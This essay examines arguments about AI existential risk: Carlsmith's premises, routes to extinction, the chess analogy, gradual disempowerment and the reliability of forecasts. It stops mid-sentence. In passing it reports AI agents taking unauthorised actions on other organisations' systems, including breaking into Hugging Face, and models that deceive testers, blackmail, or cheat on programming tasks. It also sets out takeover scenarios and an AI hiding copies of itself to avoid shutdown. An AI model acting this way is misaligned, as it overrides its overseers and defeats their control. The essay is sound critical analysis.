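The argument needs a reason to expect that a system built to do useful work would try to gain power over people. The usual reason is that power is an instrumental goal, meaning one worth pursuing because it helps achieve other goals. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh retells a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks a very capable AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. More computers would help, so the AI takes over the Earth's resources to build them.

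Swoboda and colleagues list several goals that would help an AI achieve almost any purpose: staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent, and keeping its aims from being changed. An AI trying to prove a theorem can't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't fear death. They add that people are bad at saying exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

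Still, the reasoning shows only that power would be useful to an AI, not that any particular system will seek it. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task by this afternoon would have little use for taking over the electricity grid. Developers can also train against power-seeking, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that penalising every visible attempt to gain power would do much to prevent it.

Carlsmith also calls the comparison with other species suggestive but far from airtight. People sometimes argue that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. But chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people decide how to build and train AI.

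### Multiplying links and adding routes

A common objection to any argument of this kind is that every link must hold. If even one of the premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, and several likely premises can produce an unlikely conclusion. Six links with an 80% chance each give

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

and a seventh would bring the total down to 21%. Carlsmith feels some of this doubt himself. He writes that his picture seems like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

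The number of links depends partly on how the author divides up the argument. People rarely give a premise 99%, even when they should, so splitting an argument into ten steps tends to produce a lower probability than splitting it into three. Carlsmith checked for this by condensing his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, close to his first answer. The check is weak because he already knew the result from all six.

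A stronger reply is that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, because they describe only one route to it. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay written for a contest at Open Philanthropy, estimates a larger addition. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work, by 2070, it puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 6% through loss of control and about 12% through any route involving AGI.

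Adding routes can raise a total quickly. If there are five independent routes and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to test whether the routes really are independent. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician, wrote it for people who hear about extinction and ask "But how?" The paper sorts every event in which AI kills all or almost all humans into five categories, based on who intended to kill, and includes a story for each.

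| Who intends to kill | How people die in the story | Does it need robots that can run an economy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, solar panels replace farms, and people starve | Yes |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each other's attacks until the war is worldwide | Largely |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen | Yes |
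| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations, then carry it out | Not stated |
| AI | AI systems win a war, build an economy without people, and use living things as raw material | Yes |

The list of categories is complete by definition, because any mass killing is either intended by somebody or not, so its completeness is no evidence of how likely any of them is. Each story also depends on its own chain of premises. In the one where nobody intends to kill, robots must become cheap, win legal rights, outnumber human voters and lose interest in farming, and humans must fail to reverse any of it.

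Four of the five stories depend to some degree on robots that can mine, manufacture and maintain themselves. Suppose there is a 25% chance that such robots will exist, and that each of five routes then has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but together they give

0.25 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 17%

instead of 23%. However many routes we add, the total can't exceed 25% as long as they all need the robots. So the reply that there are many routes is sound, but it adds less than it seems to when the routes share a difficult step.

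The stories also differ in how many people die. Only the one about AI systems acting on their own describes the deaths of the last survivors. In the others, "almost all" or "most" people die, or the ending leaves open whether anyone survives. These outcomes would be worse than any catastrophe in history, but some of them fall short of extinction.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith's first two premises look stronger than they did in 2021. Companies now sell AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Carlsmith had allowed a 20% chance that specialised systems without any planning would do nearly all the useful work, and the demand for agents makes that less likely. It is less clear whether today's agents meet his whole definition, which also requires a reasonably accurate idea of what power over people would bring them.

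The evidence about building safe systems is mixed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims that researchers can study separately. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions a finding that AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. Lohn adds that experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people, or how society would respond.

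These findings show that a system can mislead the people testing it, but they do not establish Carlsmith's premise that a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one that looks attractive. Nobody has measured that difference in difficulty, and it may vary between generations of AI.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' computer systems. Both companies paused some of their training or testing afterwards.

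The claim that agents act outside their limits on real systems is therefore grade 1 on the four grades of clarity. But the reason they do so matters, because an agent may break a rule to help with its current task and then stop once the task is done. Those who worry about power-seeking can answer that taking access because it is useful is pursuing an instrumental goal on a small scale. That is a fair point, but Carlsmith's argument needs systems that seek power on a scale that does $1 trillion of damage, and no known incident comes close.

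The evidence runs out beyond this point. Carlsmith lists ways a system might turn computer skills into power, including paying people, persuading or blackmailing them, cooperating with copies of itself, and inventing new technology. Many of these depend on people, and he concedes that invention may need laboratories, workers and time. Tests of what a model writes are weak evidence of whether people would act on it. Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to such advice.

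There is no evidence yet that an AI could take physical control of a country, let alone the world. No one has shown that machines could keep running without people, either. RAND's team thought this was necessary for extinction, and most of Critch and Tsimerman's stories assume it. Nobody has operated even a small version of the whole industrial chain that machines depend on, from mines to repair shops, without human workers.

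Loss of control is therefore a weak grade 3 as a path to extinction. People have observed early steps, but the later ones exist only in scenarios. New evidence for the early steps makes the path somewhat more likely, but it can't replace evidence for the later ones.

### Would people step in?

Others share the expectation of Richards and colleagues that people would intervene at checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI, though mainly from people misusing it.

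Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally, with five checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligent AI.
2. They control the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

According to this argument, people can prevent the disaster by stepping in at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues think only the decision to build comes early enough. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and hack into military networks. It could hide copies of itself in many places, or make power grids and banks so dependent on it that shutting it down would do great damage.

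Part of this conclusion follows from how Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence. An AI that is far better than humans at planning and persuasion will, almost by definition, find a way around a human obstacle that depends on those skills. The definition doesn't show that the AI could overcome physical obstacles, such as its need for human workers. An AI that traded shares or manipulated voters would be working through an economy that people still run, so it would need people until robots could replace them. Swoboda and colleagues are probably right that nobody could rely on an off switch. But they don't show that an AI could quickly do without human workers, which is the checkpoint for which Richards and colleagues had the best case.

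They see more promise in preventing a dangerous system from being built, but that works only if people recognise the danger beforehand and agree not to build it. Recognising the danger is hard because new abilities have often surprised developers, who still understand little about how their systems work inside. Cooperation is also hard. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI companies to pause their most advanced work for six months, and none did.

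The pauses of 2026 weaken this last piece of evidence a little, since they show that a company will sometimes stop work after its own systems misbehave. But pausing after its own accident is much easier for a company than agreeing with its rivals to give up a profitable technology before anything has gone wrong.

Carlsmith also expects accidents to prompt corrections, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power, that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that scientists have not cloned humans. He sees three ways correction could fail. AI might improve so fast that nobody has time to learn from small failures. Careful companies might fall behind careless ones. And a misaligned system might behave well for years because misbehaving is not yet worth the risk of getting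 caught.

### Losing power without a takeover

Checkpoints are hardest to use when no single decision looks dangerous. Kasirzadeh describes what she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the usual picture of one abrupt event. In her main scenario, the disruptions include manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations. The trigger could be a fairly modest shock that a stronger society would have survived.

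Milder forms of most of these harms already exist, so people can observe the first steps of this pathway. But Kasirzadeh does not say how to locate the critical threshold, so nobody can measure how close society is to it. The argument also depends heavily on the word "unrecoverable". Societies have collapsed before while many of their people survived, and a global collapse would need some further cause to kill everyone.

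*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that requires neither a hostile AI nor a sudden jump in what AI can do. It argues that economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour. A government that depends on taxes from its workers, for example, has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

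If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose the wages that give them influence as customers, and governments would lose a reason to care about them. A company that kept humans in charge would be slower and more expensive than competitors that relied on AI. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money persuading politicians and the public not to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that everyone would notice and resist by arguing that losing influence in one part of society makes it harder to keep in the others.

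They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments, but they no longer decide the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment leads directly to deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar sequence: capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and then they can't afford to survive.

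Statisticians already measure an early step in this pathway, which is a fall in labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has been about 60% in the United States for more than a century. A large and lasting fall would be a warning that the process might have begun. It would still be far from showing that extinction would follow, since a government could tax the machines' owners and feed everyone.

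Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in history people have organised, fought back and changed how they used new technologies. Drawing on a book on military history, he adds that a technology makes new actions possible, but people decide whether to take them.

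This objection is strongest at the end of the scenario, because people will notice that they have no food even if they don't notice that they are losing influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that resistance would come too late, because strikes would be ineffective once machines do the work and a revolt would have little chance against an automated army. But that reply depends on the capable, self-sufficient robots that other routes also need.

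Jedlička also doesn't think that opposition would make everyone safe. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to take out their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might set off serious conflict before anyone builds it. That conflict could stop a dangerous project or start a war.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Carlsmith's double-digit figure is one of the more recent published estimates, and others differ from it enormously. Lohn cites a study in which a group of people concerned about AI put the risk at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He describes the outcome as an existential catastrophe in one place and as extinction by 2100 in another, so it is not quite clear which risk the groups were estimating.

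The most elaborate exercise was a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
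| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss these results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and conclude that governments should not base decisions on such figures. They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability in three ways. An insurer can use records of similar events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which a government can't easily explain to the citizens a policy would burden.

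The anonymous blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That estimate would apply to current systems, not to the future ones that people fear.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take around 100 million predictions to be reasonably sure of telling them apart. So someone could be excellent at predicting elections and still put a one in a million risk at 1% without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most errors overstate the risk, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it. Carlsmith admits to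 a version of this problem, since most of the people he discusses the subject with share his worries.

Some forecasters express their uncertainty by giving each link a range of values. Alex Bates did this in another contest essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. He argues that averages mislead when the possible values differ so widely. Suppose there are ten equally likely possibilities for how dangerous AI is, and the risk is 0.5% in nine of them and 30% in the other. The average is about 3.5%, although the risk is probably 0.5%. But the average is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths when a government has to prepare without knowing which possibility is true. The ranges that Bates's method needs for each link are also guesses.

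Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published percentages are mostly guesses, and a law that restricted AI because the risk was 3% rather than 0.38% would have no sound basis. But their argument applies equally to low and high figures. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), made this point in a reply. He asked how they could be confident that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

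Lohn uses a six-sided die to explain the difference between an unknown probability and a low one. We have seen three of its sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. Going by the sides we have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But we have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one, because we haven't seen the other three. Lohn calls the one in six "belief" and the four in six "plausibility".

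An expert who puts the risk from AI at 25% could therefore mean two different things. The expert might think a quarter of the evidence supports a catastrophe and three-quarters counts against it. Or the expert might commit 0.1% of their belief to a catastrophe happening and 0.3% to it not happening, and leave the other 99.6% undecided. Both give odds of one to three, or 25%, but in the second case there is hardly any evidence either way, so a catastrophe remains almost entirely plausible.

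Lohn suggests that policymakers assess the strength of the evidence for a risk separately from the strength of the evidence against it. There is now strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes act outside their limits, but almost none that an AI could kill everyone and keep itself running afterwards. The evidence against the second claim is mainly that the necessary machines do not exist yet, which is reassuring about the next few years but much less so about 2070.

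## The argument that the method cannot be named in advance

Carlsmith answered the demand for a pathway by dividing the danger into premises, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the demand is a mistake. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe what would follow if someone built a superintelligence with methods like today's. They think people can know they would lose to such an AI without knowing how it would beat them.

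### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The argument uses an analogy to chess. Suppose a beginner plays Stockfish, a program that is stronger than any human. Anyone watching can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves, since a person who could would play as well as it does. A beginner who didn't expect to lose until someone described the checkmate would be making an obvious mistake.

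The book does describe one defeat, devoting one of its three parts to the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developers' control and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible scenario to show that a route to extinction is at least imaginable, without claiming that a real AI would take it.

Their caution about details makes sense, because a specific story is always less likely than the general outcome it illustrates. Suppose there are 20 ways an AI might kill everyone, only one of which can happen, and each has a 2% chance. The total is 40%, although any one story is 98% likely to be wrong. But this means that nobody can refute the book by finding a flaw in the story of Sable, which critics understandably find frustrating.

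Soares applied the same reasoning to weapons in September 2026, in the CNN story carried by Scripps News. He said the worry was "the sort of AI that does not need to take our nukes", one that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. He suggested that an AI might make new life forms in an automated laboratory, or that robots might build factories and more robots until people can no longer switch them off. He gave these only as examples, so RAND's doubts about today's warheads hardly affect his argument.

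### How chess differs from the world

People are confident about Stockfish because they have a record of past games. Chess organisations turn results into ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the stronger player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nobody can calculate D for a contest between an AI and humanity, because no such contest has taken place.

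Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. In the real world, people might switch off the AI partway through a conflict, and the AI might invent something nobody has seen before. Soares would say that the lack of fixed rules favours the AI, and it may, but it also means we can't be nearly as sure of the result as we are in chess.

The starting position also matters, and chess players begin with equal forces. A world champion left with only a king cannot checkmate anybody. In noughts and crosses, there is so little room for skill that a child who knows the game can hold any opponent to a draw. An AI would start with great speed and many copies of itself but no land, factories or army, unless people gave it some. Critics want to know whether it could win from there, which the chess comparison assumes.

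Chess also differs from inventing a rocket or a weapon because a chess program can find its best move just by calculating, while an inventor has to build things and see what happens. In a discussion among readers of Understanding AI, an online newsletter, one participant made this point about physical experiments. Another thought that an AI could get money and then pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. That would give the AI access to a laboratory, but a six-month experiment would still take six months, and the people it hired might tell others about the work.

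Yudkowsky has long expected thought to achieve a great deal with very little data. He once wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame. A reader in another Understanding AI discussion objected that people repeat this without understanding the theory. Near the Earth's surface, the effects that separate Einstein's theory from Newton's are roughly one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have thought of the theory, not that it would know the theory was true. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone building a working device has to know which theory is true, and usually needs experiments to find out.

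Skill at one task may also fail to carry over to another. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, cites Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion who believed in wild conspiracy theories. These beliefs didn't hurt his chess, so nothing forced him to correct them. The essay predicts that a future AI will have similar flaws, especially at things nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet. One reader replied that developers may well train an AI in strategic planning, getting people to do what it wants and controlling physical systems, which are a large part of what conquest would take.

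### What would have to be true

For the prediction to carry over from chess to the world, at least five things would have to hold:

1. The AI's aims conflict with people's survival, so that there is a contest at all.
2. Its advantage extends to the skills the contest requires.
3. There is a way to win from its starting position, while people still control the power stations and weapons.
4. It can find that way without long experiments that people would notice.
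5. People do not stop it in time, either by themselves or with the help of other AI systems.

Two chess players want opposite results by definition, so the chess comparison can't establish the first condition for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for it separately, and they claim that training produces aims nobody intended. Evidence for the second condition is growing, at least for work on a computer. There is very little evidence for the third and fourth, and the chess comparison can't provide any.

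The physicist Michael Nielsen makes an argument in *ASI existential risk* that doesn't require a hostile AI. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give its users, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. The chess equivalent is a beginner who beats a grandmaster by asking Stockfish for every move. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. His argument replaces the hostile AI with a person who wants to do great harm, but it still requires a method that works.

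### Can anyone test the claim?

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who doubted that an AI could break into nuclear facilities, told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The investor Marc Andreessen had raised a similar objection in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, asking what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

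A single superintelligence that left people alive would refute the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but nobody can run that test safely, and if the title is true, nobody will be left to record the result. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people usually check a forecast by setting a deadline and waiting, which is unsatisfactory here. Scientists can't test a whole nuclear winter either, so they test parts of it. Critics could similarly, and fairly, ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions about AI systems weaker than a superintelligence.

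Harford describes one attempt to use smaller disasters in this way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Nobody can safely check the largest forecasts, but people can count the smaller losses, which may be evidence about the larger ones.

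Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that small losses are a poor guide to the danger, because they expect a sharp change once an AI is strong enough to win. Before then, in their view, a clever AI would have good reason to behave, so ten quiet years would not be reassuring. But if they would expect quiet years whether or not people are in danger, those years don't support their argument either, and it needs other grounds.

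Yudkowsky has also defended himself by saying that it can be easier to predict where something ends up than how it gets there. This is often true. Climate scientists can say roughly how warm the world will be in 2100 if emissions continue, though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. They can do this because they have a well-tested theory of how carbon dioxide traps heat and can check their models against past temperatures. Stockfish's opponents can use the ratings to predict that they will lose, but there is no tested theory or past record to support predictions about superintelligence.

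### "Handwaving" and the law

Eric Xing, the machine-learning professor who doubted that an AI could easily make a virus, called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He thought it was fine in casual conversation or perhaps a debate, but not when governments write laws. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, who had found the 2023 scenarios too vague, complains that most of the AI insiders who warn of extinction know very little about the fields where they expect it to begin.

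Soares can answer that expertise in viruses or warheads helps little if the AI will need neither. That answers only part of the complaint, because any method has to work in the physical world. A biologist or an engineer can say how long such projects usually take, what supplies they require and who would notice.

Xing's point about laws is harder to answer. A law has to specify what people may not do. If nobody can name the method, a regulator can't use the chess argument to decide which materials to track or which machines to guard. The argument supports only one measure, not building the AI that would be the stronger player. Yudkowsky and Soares do want a worldwide halt, which is the most expensive policy, but this argument for it has the fewest steps that anyone can check.

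People who fear an AI takeover don't have to argue this way. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, described how a takeover might unfold in a series of lectures in November 2026. He says AI systems would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He compares the takeover with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own test. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that they did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those exceptions are very large, but a critic can examine each of Christiano's steps, and a government could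 work on defences against them one at a time.

### Parables in place of evidence

The most detailed attack on the book came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), they complained that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter on why an AI would have harmful aims contains about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real AI systems. The founders have a commercial interest in whether AI is treated as dangerous, but anyone with the book can check their complaint.

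A parable can explain an argument but can't show that the argument is true. Barnett and colleagues give a good example from the book's online appendix, which considers whether it would help if AI improved slowly. The appendix compares AI to captive dragons that would roast their owners once fully grown, however long that took. Dragons don't exist, so the comparison gives no evidence about whether slower AI progress would be safer.

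The book's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet it produced people who love ice cream, which nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems equally unpredictable desires. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since someone raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

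That difference weakens the analogy with evolution. But their comparison with raising children proves little, since many children reject what their parents taught them. A child also starts with a human brain, which an AI lacks.

The appendix does list some evidence, including AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in this behaviour, while Barnett and colleagues call it rare and all too human. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the distinction hardly mattered, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. The reader is right, since an AI's desires can conflict with people's without being strange.

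Barnett and colleagues also try to show that the theory could explain away any good behaviour. If a coworker brings home-made cookies to the office, it might be a plot to poison everyone, but without evidence of one we eat them. This is sensible because people have shared food countless times and know how rarely anyone poisons it. We have no such experience with an AI that could safely stop pretending to be friendly. Friendly behaviour today is some evidence of friendly aims, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether an AI with other aims would behave differently, which nobody yet knows.

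Of the questions the two sides dispute, timing is the closest to one that evidence could answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because they have to set an AI's aims while it is still weak and can't find out whether they succeeded until it is strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between weak and strong will be so sharp. They compare an AI at the middle stage to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that if AI systems spend years at that stage, people will see problems and correct them, as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

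Other experts disagree at the same point. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed on what AI could do at the time. They disagreed about how fast its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the podcast, disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. If this is true more widely, evidence about the middle stage could change some minds.

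Another reader of the Mechanize essay objected that a sound argument about the future doesn't need experiments, since some behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Barnett and colleagues had already granted part of this, as they wanted evidence for the theory behind the prediction, not proof from an existing superintelligence. That is a fair request, because the argument starts from a premise about how training shapes an AI's aims, and only evidence can show whether that premise is true.

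### What intelligence cannot do

Some critics think the chess argument overestimates intelligence. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that such reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain", according to Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. This objection applies better to Carlsmith's premises than to the chess argument, which mostly doesn't rely on a chain of premises. Optimists also use long chains. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47.

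Pinker returned to the subject in an exchange of public letters in the autumn of 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, had challenged him to a debate, but Pinker preferred to argue in writing. As Alexander quotes him, Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine.

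Alexander replied that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been clearly cleverer than the last. He reminded Pinker of an exchange in 2022 about models that could not add one trophy to two. Pinker had doubted that larger versions would do much better, but they soon did. Alexander also cited research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, on subjects from grammar to programming. He mocked the idea that we can't rank minds by mentioning a spoof paper, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because a thing can be tall but thin, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

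Alexander has the better record on whether AI will keep improving. His evidence also answers part of the point about Bobby Fischer, because general-purpose models that improve at one kind of task have tended to improve at others. But the tests he cites take place on a computer. They show that models have become much better at answering questions and writing programs, not how quickly an AI could learn things that nobody has yet observed. Although Pinker was wrong about the trophies, his point about experiments is still a good one.

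Physical limits can make an advantage in intelligence less useful. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster whose first measurements are 1,000 times more accurate can then predict only about 20 days further ahead, because the error grows 1,000-fold in about ten doublings. Someone who agrees with Soares could reply that an AI doesn't need perfect foresight, only much better foresight than its opponents. That would be enough in some contests, but in others, such as breaking a well-designed code, even an enormous advantage might achieve nothing.

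The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Pinker and says there can be no superhuman mind, because humans can already explain anything that can be explained. Häggström (2022) is unconvinced, because even if human understanding has no limit in principle, people have plenty of shortcomings now, and nothing in Deutsch's theory rules out robots that could exterminate them. Häggström seems right. A beginner with unlimited time and paper could work out every move that the chess program Stockfish makes, but would still lose to it in a game with normal time limits.

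Pinker's next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a method of extinction from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In it, an AI releases germs that spread unnoticed to almost everyone, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

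The passage is more useful to a critic than Soares's answer, even though it sounds like science fiction. It describes what happens to isolated survivors, who were the main obstacle in RAND's pathogen scenario. A virologist could also assess whether a germ could plausibly infect nearly everyone without causing symptoms until a chemical triggered it. People who give such details risk ridicule, which Soares can avoid by giving few.

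### Gowers and the threats nobody could imagine

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medalist, changed his view of the danger without anyone giving him a method. He writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026) that until recently he had worried much more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would have to be able to want things before it could want to kill anyone, and that it wasn't clear an AI could.

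Gowers now thinks he was offering "layer-1 arguments", his term for the first objections that occur to people, and that others worked out replies to them long ago. The reply to the objection about wants is that Stockfish probably wants nothing in the sense that a person does, but still plays as if it wanted to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly points out that an AI can pursue a strategy whether or not it is conscious.

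Several things led Gowers to reconsider. Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy of ways AI might kill everyone, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Gowers also learned some disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident. Then another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he read within a day and found better than he had expected. He admits he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do.

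He writes that he is far too unsure to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he wants more people to think about the question because so much is at stake. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows whether they could lower it by that much. His change of mind is evidence that some quick dismissals of the risk are poor, but not that there is a pathway from AI to human deaths, and he doesn't claim that it is.

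The political scientist James Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we can't currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues interpret his question as an argument for discounting the threat, and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, viruses were hard to imagine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They also suggest that people guessing how a superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

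The argument is right that failing to imagine a threat does not prove safety. The example of viruses is less helpful, because people saw epidemics kill their neighbours long before they knew the cause, whereas nobody has seen deaths on that scale from AI. The example is also chosen with hindsight, from the unimagined threats that turned out to be real. Most of the things our ancestors failed to imagine never hurt anyone.

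### Three meanings of a missing pathway

Some defenders argue that the lack of a specified pathway is itself a reason for concern, which is a stronger claim than saying it should not reassure us. They could mean that it makes disaster more likely, that it leaves people not knowing what to defend, or that it makes the size of the risk more uncertain.

The calculation applied earlier to RAND's search can also test the claim about likelihood. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the probability of a real path before anyone looks, and d the chance that a search would find it. If the searchers find nothing, and never report a path that isn't real, the probability becomes

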